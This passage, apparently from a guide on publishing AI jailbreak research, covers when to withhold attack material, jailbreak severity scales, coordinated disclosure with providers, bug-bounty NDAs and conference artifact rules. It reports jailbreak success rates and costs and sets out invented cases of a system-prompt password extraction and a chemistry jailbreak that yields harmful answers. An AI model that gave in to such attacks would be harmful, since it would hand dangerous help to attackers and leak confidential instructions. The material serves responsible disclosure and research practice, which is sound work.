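The FAR.AI results also contain the best evidence that publication could help unskilled attackers. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones (385 of 500, as the published totals imply). On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Since every ingredient was public, the difference came from knowing how to combine them. Publishing a finished combination gives that knowledge to people who lack it, even if each ingredient was already known.

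Withholding an attack does less to prevent misuse if attackers can find one without an expert's help. FAR.AI's basic search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although these figures presumably exclude the work of building the search program. The case for withholding is therefore fairly weak for those two models. It is stronger for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where the same search found no universal jailbreak and FAR.AI puts the cost above $14,200. Researchers will most want to publish attacks on well-defended models like these, even though those attacks are the most worth withholding.

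Attacks can transfer to models that the researcher never tested, and one provider's fix doesn't protect another provider's customers. But transfer is uneven. JailbreakBench found that a popular prompt worked on Vicuna but failed on the GPT models. A team can therefore try its attack on the other major services with a few requests and warn any provider whose model is vulnerable. Open-weight models remain a problem because their developers can publish a safer version but can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

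Another reason to withhold material is that a team can release it later but can't recall it once strangers have copied it. This strongly supports waiting when in doubt, but it is a poor reason for permanent secrecy, because the provider could retire the model during a 90-day delay and end any chance of a rerun. If the team expects a long delay, it should ask an outside group to rerun the evaluation in confidence while the model is still available.

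### Rating how serious an attack is

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on;
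- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower.

One of Anthropic's examples shows why a severity rating needs a date. In it, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the vulnerability then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour has a severity rating of zero.

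In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from zero to three, and that capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Kumari's *Explained*, a guide for the newspaper Business Standard, describes ease of discovery as how easily others can find and reproduce the technique. A paper that makes its attack easy to rerun could therefore raise the attack's rating.

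A severity rating alone isn't enough to decide whether to publish an attack, because it doesn't measure how much danger publication would add. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. But publishing the confidential technique could add a lot of danger, while publishing the public one adds almost none. A team can adapt the scale by scoring its attack twice, as things stand and as they would stand after publication, and using the difference to decide.

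Who scores the jailbreaks also matters. When WIRED asked about FAR.AI's results, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind answered that they were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. That is a fair objection to a simple count, but readers can't test it unless somebody other than the provider grades each jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want developers to publish their grading rules and allow appeals to an independent expert. Both frameworks cover only cyberattacks, so a team with prompts about chemical weapons needs a different framework.

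### Deciding what to release

A team should decide separately whether to publish each group of prompts, each set of outputs and each program. Four questions are usually enough for each decision.

The team first asks who would gain from publishing the item. A benefit to "the community" is too vague to weigh against a risk, so the team should name specific groups, such as developers who could fix the weakness, customers who could protect themselves, and attackers with and without technical skill.

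It then asks how much the item adds to what is already public. The comparison must use the finished item, as the FAR.AI figures show, and include what people can get from models with weak safeguards. For chemistry or biology, this takes a specialist. It also takes someone outside the team, because the authors want to publish. The Frontier Model Forum has experts review all its own material on AI and cyber threats before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page.

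The team next considers whether anyone can repair the problem. If a repair would remove most of the danger, the team can wait for it and then publish. Waiting achieves little when a repair wouldn't help, as with harmful content in outputs, so the team then has to choose between restricted access and permanent removal.

Finally, the team asks whether one of the partial releases described earlier would support the paper's claim. A few redacted responses that outside experts have confirmed may be enough to show that a service can give dangerous answers, but they aren't enough to show that one service is safer than another. If the team can't safely release enough evidence for its claim, it should make a smaller claim.

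A paper that withholds material should state why. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety results for dozens of models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. That reason no longer applies once the company stops using the test, whereas the risk of misuse may last much longer. A reader who knows which reason applies can tell when to ask for the material again.

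In one version of the invented evaluation, the 200 prompts try to make the model reveal a made-up password that the team placed in the system prompt. Attackers would learn nothing new from the prompts, whose wordings have been on public websites for years, and the 120 successful answers contain only the made-up password. The results would help companies that put confidential text in their system prompts. The team can publish everything, perhaps after giving the provider a few days' notice.

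In the other version, the team has combined known techniques into a new attack that makes the model answer questions about dangerous chemicals. An outside chemist reads the 120 successful responses and finds that 15 give help beyond what is easy to look up. The attack also succeeds 90 times in 1,000 on a second provider's model. The first provider fixes its service, lowering the attack's success rate there to 0.4%, but the second hasn't replied.

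| Item | Planted password | Dangerous chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Public | Approved readers only while the second model is vulnerable, then reconsidered |
| Responses | Public | Closed archive, with a redacted sample for the public |
| Program that generates attacks | Public | Withheld |
| Program that computes the rates | Public | Public |
| Labels, judge's rule and run record | Public | Public, after a check that they don't reveal the attack |
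| What the public can do | Recompute the rate, check the labels and rerun the evaluation | Recompute the rate from the labels |

The repair changes only the first row of the chemistry column. Even after both providers have fixed their services, the 15 useful answers should stay out of the public release. The other 105 shouldn't be released automatically either, since one chemist can make mistakes and several harmless-looking answers may be more useful together.

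### Coordinated disclosure step by step

Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected provider first and publishing after an agreed period for repair. The team with the chemistry attack, which finished its run on 6 May 2026, could proceed as follows.

1. The team saves its evidence, deposits dated hashes of the responses, and stops collecting harmful answers once it has enough to establish the rate.
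2. It reads the terms of the provider's reporting channel before sending anything, because submitting a report may commit it to secrecy.
3. On 11 May it sends the provider a description of the attack, the run record and the smallest amount of harmful text that proves the point.
4. It tests whether other services are affected and informs their providers, or asks an independent coordinator to do so.
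5. It agrees a publication date with them. Ninety days would end on 9 August. The agreement should also cover what happens if somebody else publishes the attack first, or if the provider needs more time.
6. After the provider announces a repair, the team sends the same 1,000 requests again and saves the new outputs.
7. It publishes the paper with the date of each step, what the provider confirmed, and anything that the provider asked it to leave out.

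The sixth step is easy to skip, but it gives the team dated outputs from before and after the repair, which will help readers interpret a later failed rerun.

On the third step, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access route and the location. A good run record already contains all four, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free text box.

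On 11 July 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and allowed 90 days before publishing. As far as they could tell, the attack worked on no other production model they had tested, so a fix by OpenAI could remove most of the risk of publishing the attack text. No fix could remove the risk of publishing personal details from the extracted text, and the researchers masked those details in the example they printed.

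In 2024, Carlini and colleagues published *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They obtained OpenAI's permission before extracting part of its models' weights and deleted the extracted data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, they left out a number describing the size of its GPT-3.5 models, though OpenAI confirmed that their figure was correct. Readers can't check the figure, but OpenAI's confirmation is much stronger evidence than the researchers' word alone. Any team that agrees to remove a result could ask the provider for a similar statement in return.

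### Embargoes and confidentiality agreements

An embargo delays publication until a fixed date or event, while a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) may last indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that researchers in conventional cybersecurity used to accept embargoes of a few months and could warn other affected parties privately in the meantime. They argue that AI companies have replaced this custom with NDAs that protect the companies' reputations more than they protect the public.

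Their main examples are the programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They quote OpenAI's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent".

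OpenAI's wording covers all three kinds of material that an evaluation produces. Prompts are source data, completions are harvested outputs, and findings would include the labels and the attack success rate. A team that ran the invented evaluation inside such a programme might not be allowed to publish even the 12.0%, with or without a repair. Anthropic's wording allows for publication with consent. Both sets of terms also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second provider whose model has the same weakness.

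Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that these rules have a purpose, since early publication of a weapons-related jailbreak could do serious harm. That danger is a reason to embargo the attack text and place lasting limits on the harmful answers, but not to let a company control whether anyone learns, a year after the repair, that the weakness existed.

Before joining a programme or submitting anything, a team that wants to publish should ask in writing whether the agreement covers the team's earlier work, whether it allows the team to inform other providers, and whether it allows the team to publish labels and rates after a repair.

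Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has less restrictive terms. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same attack to other companies. They think external pressure explains the difference from the weapons programme, because Anthropic created the cyber programme after the government intervened. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Anthropic may also regard weapons instructions as more dangerous to release than cyber techniques.

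Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, if they have one. Google says such programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons but found no way to describe an attack method and received no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it could acknowledge reports and agree publication dates.

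Longpre and colleagues found that 9 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed allow public disclosure, including one each at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This seems more encouraging than the previous account, but the two are compatible because several of the surveyed systems handle conventional software vulnerabilities, and Google's sends complaints about a model's content elsewhere. A researcher with a jailbreak may find that the channel with the best terms doesn't accept it.

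Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. The NDAs would also allow reports to governments and other providers. This would be a large improvement for the public, but others can't recompute the results from a general description. To make that possible, the agreement would also have to let researchers release the judge's rule and the label for every response, which need not reveal the attack.

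### Sending one report to several providers

Coordinating an embargo is harder when an attack affects several companies, because each has its own reporting form, rules and schedule. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting arrangements and better protection for outside researchers. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, is an attempt to provide the shared reporting arrangements. A researcher fills in one form, with only six required fields, and can send the report to several developers, coordinators and incident databases, or download it and send it personally.

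Researchers can report a flaw to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has arranged disclosure between researchers and software companies since 1988. According to the university, the center's experts review a report and, if they think it justified, organise disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue a public identifier and a notice about the flaw. For a paper on an API-hosted model, such a notice would be useful evidence because it would give readers a dated statement from someone other than the researchers or the provider. It would also remain available after a repair had made the attack impossible to repeat.

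FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. At its launch in July, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A team that uses it should still contact each affected provider directly and keep a dated copy of every message for the disclosure timeline in its paper.

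## What conferences require and what reviewers can check

Leading security conferences now ask for the material behind a paper, known as its artifact. A volunteer artifact evaluation committee (AEC) downloads the artifact, tries it out and awards badges that appear on the paper. A separate programme committee decides which papers to accept. According to the *Call for AEC Members* from the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), the artifact reviewers are mainly experienced graduate students and postdocs, and each review takes about 10 to 15 hours.

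### What the badges certify

There are usually three badges. The definitions below follow IEEE S&P, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

| Badge | What the reviewers confirm | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can download the artifact from a permanent public archive | Whether the files work |
| Functional | The artifact has adequate instructions, includes the key parts described in the paper, and runs on machines other than the authors' | Whether it gives the published results |
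| Reproduced | The reviewers used the artifact to get results that support the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance | Whether the method was sound |

For an API-hosted model, readers can't tell from the "reproduced" badge whether the reviewer did a recomputation, such as counting 120 successes in the saved labels, or a rerun, which involves sending new requests. IEEE S&P's criterion is whether the committee can "independently repeat the experiments", which fits a rerun better. But if the provider has retired the model, only recomputation is possible.

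Conferences also differ in how closely reproduced results must match the published ones. IEEE S&P doesn't expect exact results and accepts scaled-down experiments. SPLASH, a programming conference that uses ACM's badges, asks reviewers to confirm every claim, except minor ones with a very good excuse, and ideally to get the exact published results. New calls to a hosted model will rarely meet that standard.

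NDSS authors can request the functional and reproduced badges without the available one, according to *The goals of artifact evaluation*, written by a reviewer who has served on artifact evaluation committees since 2021. Readers of such a paper never see the files that the reviewers checked.

### The rules at USENIX Security

USENIX Security probably has the strictest artifact rules of the leading security conferences. In 2025, it expected authors to share the artifacts for accepted papers by default, and for 2026 it made acceptance conditional on sharing them. Authors had to deposit their artifacts soon after the first decision, within a week for most papers. Before the final paper was due, the artifact committee compared the deposited files with those the authors had submitted for review and with what they had promised in the paper. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, a paper that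 fails this check or misses the deadline loses its acceptance.

USENIX requires the files to be in an archive that offers permanent storage, such as Zenodo, FigShare, Dryad or Software Heritage. It doesn't accept personal websites or GitHub, so a project like JailbreakBench would need to deposit a second copy elsewhere.

Evidence of broken links supports this rule. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* reports that about 20% of shared artifacts were inaccessible four years after publication, mostly those on personal and academic websites. *The goals of artifact evaluation* includes a check of old links from several conferences. ACSAC, an applied security conference, accepted almost any link in 2024, and 16 of that year's 53 links no longer worked. Some had pointed to a service that hides authors' names during review and isn't meant for permanent storage. Only two of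 the 828 USENIX Security links from 2020 to 2025 were broken.

In 2026, authors who couldn't share an artifact had to explain why when they submitted the paper, and the paper's reviewers judged the explanation. If the reviewers didn't accept it, the authors had to share the artifact or have the paper rejected. A valid reason for withholding one part, such as a proprietary dataset, didn't justify withholding the rest. USENIX recommended restricted access for sensitive artifacts, but authors who restricted access to other artifacts, even after the evaluation, would lose their acceptance. Checking whether artifacts worked and reproduced the results remained optional.

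The release plan for the invented evaluation, with one public deposit and one restricted deposit, mostly fits these rules. Withholding the 50 prompts to keep them out of training data is harder to justify. USENIX gives licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns as examples of acceptable reasons, but doesn't mention this one. The list isn't exhaustive, so the team should ask the chairs before submitting.

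In its preliminary call for 2027, USENIX requires every submission to include an Open Science appendix that lists the artifacts and explains how to get them, or why the authors can't provide them. Authors have a three-day grace period after the paper deadline to anonymise and upload the files, which they then can't change. In the first cycle, papers were due on 25 August 2026 and artifacts on 28 August. The team in the invented evaluation, which finished its run on 6 May and could publish after 9 August, would have had about two weeks before the paper deadline.

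The links and files must not identify the authors. For an API evaluation, this means searching the response logs as well as the code, because the saved metadata may contain an account or organisation name.

"Adversarial risk" is now one of the listed reasons for not making an artifact public, along with licensing restrictions and harm to study subjects. USENIX still asks authors to submit non-public artifacts to reviewers in confidence if at all possible. If a confidentiality agreement or the law prevents that, the authors must say so in the appendix. Acceptance depends on publishing everything that can be public, and the artifact committee checks this again before publication. Checks of whether artifacts work and results can be reproduced are still optional.

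USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, though it strongly encourages one and can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. It also no longer accepts replication submissions, and doesn't explain why in the call. A team that repeats a published evaluation and gets a different result will therefore need to offer a further contribution or publish elsewhere.

### How other conferences compare

| Conference | What is mandatory | What authors may leave out | Who judges the excuse |
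|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2026 | Public artifacts in a permanent archive | Parts they can't share for legal or ethical reasons | The paper's reviewers |
| USENIX Security 2027 | An Open Science appendix, and publication of every artifact that can be public | Parts affected by licences, adversarial risk or harm to study subjects | Not stated, presumably the programme committee |
| ACM CCS 2026 | An Open Science appendix listing every artifact needed to evaluate the main contributions | Parts they justify withholding, including attack methods that are dangerous to release early | Not stated, presumably the programme committee |
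| IEEE S&P 2027 | No artifacts | All artifacts | Nobody, since no excuse is needed |
| NDSS 2027 | No artifacts | All artifacts | Nobody, since no excuse is needed |

The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) encourages authors who can't share everything to provide partial, synthetic or redacted artifacts that still let reviewers assess the method. This suits attack research well, because a team can often use harmless prompts to show how its code works. AsiaCCS's *Call for Papers* for 2027 also asks for an Open Science appendix with every submission.

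At NDSS, authors can choose to submit an artifact after their paper is accepted. If the artifact passes evaluation, they get a two-page appendix describing it, according to NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* page. Artifact evaluation is also optional at IEEE S&P, which accepts a delayed release, for example when an attack is under embargo. It does not evaluate proprietary artifacts that will never become public.

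IEEE S&P is stricter about disclosure. In its 2027 call for papers, it requires authors to report vulnerabilities to the affected companies by the rebuttal deadline, when their answers to reviewers' questions are due, unless the chairs agree to a longer delay. Reviewers can reject a paper over missing disclosure. The conference also publishes a short statement with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. If reviewers could not check the results for a hosted model, they could say so in this statement.

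NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, used a reproducibility challenge to invite the wider research community to reproduce its papers, according to *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023).

None of these conferences appears to have an artifact rule specifically for API-hosted models. USENIX's guidance for machine learning papers covers which papers are in scope and requires each to describe the assumed attacker, but it doesn't mention closed models. IEEE S&P comes closer by requiring authors who use or study generative AI to disclose this and explain why. Reviewers therefore have to apply general rules about code and data to experiments whose most important component belongs to an outside company.

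### Reviewing the invented evaluation

Suppose the invented paper reports an attack success rate of 12.0% for the API-hosted model and 20.0% for the open-weight model, each from 1,000 responses, and its authors apply for all three badges. For the functional and reproduced badges, USENIX requires an artifact appendix that lists the paper's main claims and the experiment that supports each one. The authors should say in the appendix whether each rate comes from saved outputs or needs new API calls.

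The reviewer starts by checking that the files contain what the authors promised in the paper. For example, the paper may describe labels for all 2,000 responses when the file contains only 1,960. The authors may have forgotten to export the 40 requests recorded as blocked during the run. This check can reveal missing files, dead links, published API keys and changes made since submission, but it can't show whether anything in the files is true.

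Next, the reviewer recomputes the table from the saved outputs and labels, which takes minutes on a laptop. For the hosted model, the reviewer should count 120 successes in 1,000 responses. The other entries in the run record should match too, including the 31 responses that reached the length limit and the 360 with the second fingerprint. A mismatch would suggest an arithmetic error, an undocumented exclusion or a table made from a different run.

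The reviewer should also check the judge by reading a random sample of responses from each label. In the saved files, the reviewer can spot careless fabrication, such as timestamps outside the stated dates or the same answer to several prompts, but probably not careful fabrication.

The local part comes next because it incurs no API fees and the reviewer can control the conditions. IEEE S&P limited proposed experiments to one day in its 2026 instructions, so the authors might offer a shorter version that sends each of the 200 prompts once. If the true success rate is 20%, the reviewer should expect about 40 successes, though chance variation could usually put the number anywhere from 29 to 51. The authors should state such a range in advance, or the reviewer will have to decide what counts as a match after seeing the result.

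This run can reveal missing packages, file paths that exist only on the authors' computer, the wrong chat template or an unrecorded system prompt. A match also supports the parts both halves share, but it isn't direct evidence about the API-hosted model.

Finally, the reviewer pays for a small sample of API calls. Twenty calls are too few, because if the true success rate is still 12%, there is about an 8% chance that none will succeed. At that rate, one call for each of 100 randomly chosen prompts should produce about 12 successes, usually between 6 and 18. The reviewer needs the original settings and should save every response, including the model name returned with it.

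Before running the code, the reviewer should check where it sends requests, because a dishonest author could direct them to a private server that returns prepared answers. Running hostile prompts could get the reviewer's own account suspended, and a key from the authors would let them see when the reviewer used it. It would be safer for the committee chairs to hold a key with a spending limit and to ask for a copy of any written permission from the provider.

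A rerun result near 12% would make fabrication unlikely, but results vary too much by chance for a rerun to confirm the exact figure of 12.0%. A result of zero could mean that the provider had fixed the model in the meantime, because the team collected its outputs in May, and reviewers of a paper submitted in August may not call the model until autumn.

If the team has reported the weakness, a reviewer should run the API sample early in the review, before the provider repairs the weakness. A few successful calls would independently confirm that it existed. Because reviews are confidential, the committee would have to let the team publish how many calls succeeded and on what date.

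### Checking material that will not be public

In the chemistry version of the invented evaluation, the team withholds its attack prompts and most of the responses. USENIX's 2026 rules still allow the team to apply for the functional and reproduced badges. Reviewers must treat artifacts as confidential and keep no copies afterwards. The team isn't supposed to know who the reviewers are, so it should provide a link that reviewers can use without applying for access by name.

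This material would be harder to get evaluated at IEEE S&P. The attack prompts might qualify as a delayed release, but the 15 responses that contain useful chemistry should never become public. The team could leave those responses out and apply with only the labels, the analysis code and whatever else it can eventually release.

Dangerous content requires more than confidentiality. Reviewers volunteer to test software, and most have neither a reason to read instructions involving dangerous chemicals nor the training to judge them. It makes more sense for them to check the labels and file hashes while a qualified chemist reads a random sample of the responses. The chemist, rather than the authors, should choose the sample.

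The ordinary reviewers can test the attack program with harmless requests in place of the chemistry prompts. This would show that the program runs, but not that it achieves the published rate. USENIX also requires authors to flag any artifact that performs malicious or destructive operations by design, and the 2026 NDSS *Call for Artifacts* has a similar rule. An attack program may well fall under these rules, and the warning lets reviewers isolate it before they run it.

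### Evidence on whether the rules work

Olszewski and colleagues give the most detailed account of security research before artifact evaluation became common. They examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published between 2013 and 2022 at USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, ACM CCS and NDSS. They searched the web and the authors' own sites but found no public code for about 60% of the papers.

They then tried to run the 298 artifacts they had found. They allowed up to an hour for setting up and debugging each one and ten hours for training a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure. 56% of the artifacts didn't run, and 59 (20%) ran and gave the published results. Those 59 represent about 8% of all the papers. Most of the rest ran but lacked necessary inputs or didn't produce the relevant output, such as a program that was supposed to demonstrate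 a performance gain but printed only a completion message.

The one-hour limit makes these figures somewhat pessimistic, since a researcher with more time could probably have fixed more of the artifacts. The most common problem was missing or outdated version information for software packages, which authors can largely prevent. These papers also involved models that their authors had trained. A paper on an API-hosted model can fail in all the same ways, and the model can also become unavailable.

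Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the availability of code after USENIX introduced artifact evaluation in 2020 (p = 0.068). This is weak evidence that artifact evaluation made no difference, because there were only three years of data after the change and the test appears to combine all four conferences, although only USENIX Security had an evaluation committee in those years. Submission was also voluntary at the time, so the result is of little use for judging today's mandatory rules.

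Olszewski and colleagues followed the instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX had evaluated in 2022 and agreed with the badges in 15 cases. Most disagreements arose because only the committee had access to something, or because software packages had changed. An API key given only to reviewers would cause the same kind of access problem.

*Not All Those Who Share Are Lost* (Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues, 2026) covers far more papers in less depth. It introduces ArtiFinder, a program that finds links to artifacts in papers, and applies it to nearly 9,000 papers published at the same four conferences since 2000. Artifact sharing rose steadily over that period and varied widely between areas of security. Sharing did not consistently increase after recent policy changes, but the changes coincided with a clear move to stable hosting services.

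A link shows only that the authors shared something, so we can't tell from these results how many artifacts work. We also can't learn much from them about USENIX's strictest rule, because Vansteenhuyse and colleagues presented the paper at the first conference where it applied.

*ReproDB*, which collects evaluation results from 13 security and systems conferences, identifies open-science policies as the strongest influence on participation in artifact evaluation. This seems to suggest the opposite, but participation can increase without more papers sharing artifacts. If authors who would once have put their code on GitHub now deposit it on Zenodo and submit it for a badge, participation and stable hosting both increase while the share of papers with artifacts stays the same.

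### The dispute over mandatory availability

Critics of mandatory availability worry that it rewards authors for depositing files even if no one can reproduce the results. Badge counts from *Security Conferences*, a page of the *ReproDB* project, and from IEEE S&P's 2026 *Results* page give this worry some support.

| Conference | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2024 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
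| USENIX Security 2025, sharing expected by default | 394 | 204 | 150 |
| NDSS 2026, voluntary | 112 | 97 | 70 |
| IEEE S&P 2026, voluntary | 56 | 46 | 37 |

When USENIX began to expect sharing, the number of available artifacts nearly tripled, but the ratio of reproduced badges to available artifacts fell from 70% to 38%. Many authors evidently did only what the conference expected. *The goals of artifact evaluation* urges conferences to steer authors away from "an easy available badge" when a little more effort would earn a functional one.

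However, the number of reproduced badges rose by about half, from 99 to 150, an improvement that isn't visible in the percentages. Unless the number of accepted papers grew just as fast, a larger share of the conference's papers passed the most demanding check. The new policy doesn't seem to have discouraged authors from seeking this badge, although we can't tell from the counts whether it caused the increase.

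USENIX defends its approach by distinguishing access from reproduction. It says that research results should be accessible and that empirical studies should be reproducible "if possible". It also says that artifacts help the programme committee review the paper. The optional badges involve a harder test, so their deadline is later to give authors time to prepare.

Reviewers' time is another obstacle to making reproduction compulsory. USENIX assigns at least two reviewers to each artifact. At the 10 to 15 hours per review that NDSS expects, fully checking all 394 artifacts from 2025 would take roughly 8,000 to 12,000 hours of volunteer work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do some of this work. Their system set up 28% of the runnable artifacts by itself, which would still leave most of the work to people.

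Compulsory reproduction might also achieve less than its supporters hope. According to *The goals of artifact evaluation*, reviewers are very unlikely to notice a bug that invalidates a paper's findings, and even less likely to catch an author who fakes the results. Public files let later readers look for what the reviewers missed. Neither requirement guarantees that other researchers can build on the work. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts* that artifact evaluation has made artifacts more common and better but has not yet increased their reuse. Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) report in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results Reproduced Badges* that they could reuse only 44% of the 97 badged artifacts they tried.

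CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware, dropped its reproduced badge in 2025 and now concentrates on reuse. It asks authors to imagine a first-year graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact changed to do something new. If the artifact comes from an evaluation of an API-hosted model, that student probably won't be able to call the model. Requiring authors to make artifacts available is therefore especially valuable for such papers, but only if the deposit includes the saved outputs. USENIX's 2027 call lists source code, datasets, models, benchmarks and scripts as examples of artifacts, but doesn't mention raw model responses. A team that deposits only its prompts and code might pass the availability check even though nobody could recompute its results after the model is retired.

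## Rerunning a published evaluation and interpreting a different result

Suppose a second team reruns the invented evaluation in April 2027. The provider still lists the original snapshot, so the team sends it the same 200 prompts, five times each. It counts 90 successes in 1,000 responses, where the first team counted 120, so the attack success rate has fallen from 12.0% to 9.0%. The drop could be due to chance, a changed model, a repair, a different judge, or a mistake in the second team's set-up or the original paper. The team can usually narrow down the cause by checking these possibilities in a sensible order.

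### The order of the checks

1. Before it has any results, the team writes down what it would accept as a match.
2. It recomputes the published rates from the saved outputs and labels, and should get exactly 120 out of 1,000. If it doesn't, it should find out why before going on, because there is little point in comparing a new rate with an old one that nobody can derive.
3. It reruns the local half with the original model files, lock file and chat template. A mismatch here points to the second team's set-up or to something both halves share, such as the judge.
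4. It reruns the API half on the original snapshot with the settings in the run record, and saves every response.
5. It sends the same requests to the snapshot's successor and reports the result as a new measurement.

A lower rate on the successor model isn't a failed reproduction, since the original paper made no claim about that model. The new result should have its own row in the results table, with the new identifier and the date.

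The steps are ordered from least to most demanding, but if the provider has announced a shutdown date for the snapshot, the team should collect the API responses first, because the saved files will still be available next month. Running the successor in the same week as the original is also useful. The two sets of responses then share the prompts, code, judge and date, so the gap between them is a fairly clean measure of the difference between the models. Later teams will be able to call only the successor, and they will need that figure to connect their results to the original paper.

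Before paying for 1,000 calls, the team can send ten and compare the returned model name and the input token counts with the original log. This costs a few cents and catches most redirected model names and missing system prompts.

### What happened with 85 software engineering papers

Angermeir and colleagues tried something similar with published research. They searched 425 papers from a leading 2024 software engineering conference, found 78 that ran experiments with language models, and added seven papers with artifact badges from another conference. Of these 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed to have complete, executable artifacts, but only five were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of those five and fully reproduced none.

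Most of the losses happened before anyone called a model. Thirty-five of the 85 papers provided no code or data, and another 15 provided artifacts too incomplete to recover. Eight papers didn't say which model they had used. Among the 18 promising papers, the team met these obstacles, sometimes several in one paper:

| Obstacle | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Incomplete artifact | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting package versions | 6 |
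| General faults in the code | 5 |
| Retired model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Artifact that doesn't run | 2 |
| No handling of errors | 2 |
| Retired outside service | 1 |

Of these obstacles, only the retirement of models is specific to commercial models. The others are old problems that authors could have prevented. Angermeir and colleagues chose not to ask the original authors for help, to keep their attempt independent, so a team that does ask may have more success.

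They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. Only one study, on translating code between programming languages, reached the spending limit, after 15 runs at about $30 each. The other four cost between $30 and $40 for all 30 runs, which must have been very little compared with the labour of getting the code to work.

The team then checked whether its own runs were likely to produce each published value. It used the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every observed value a random weight and calculates percentiles from the weighted values. The team did this 10,000 times and averaged the percentiles. It considered a published value likely to be reproducible if the value lay between the averaged 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The method's weakness is that 30 runs provide little information about extremes, and the interval can't extend beyond the lowest and highest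 values observed.

| Task | Published values inside the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code (two averages checked) | None | Not reproduced |
| Summarising code | None | Not reproduced |
| Writing regular expressions | 5 of 26 | Not reproduced |
| Detecting vulnerabilities | About two-thirds | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing log files | 25 of 32 | Partly reproduced |

Full reproduction is hard to achieve when a study reports many values. Even if nothing had changed, about one value in 20 should fall outside a 95% interval, so a study with 26 values would usually have at least one miss. But chance can't explain 21 misses out of 26. It also can't explain the result of the translation study, which had reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python, when the best of the 15 new runs reached 56%.

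These failures don't show that the original results were wrong. The papers on translation, summarisation and vulnerability detection didn't name a snapshot, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. For the study of regular expressions, they used a later snapshot than the June 2023 version named in the paper. In four of the five cases, they may therefore have tested a later snapshot than the original study did. They also had to write their own software to run the translated programs, and a missing component in that software could have made correct translations fail.

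### The two security tasks

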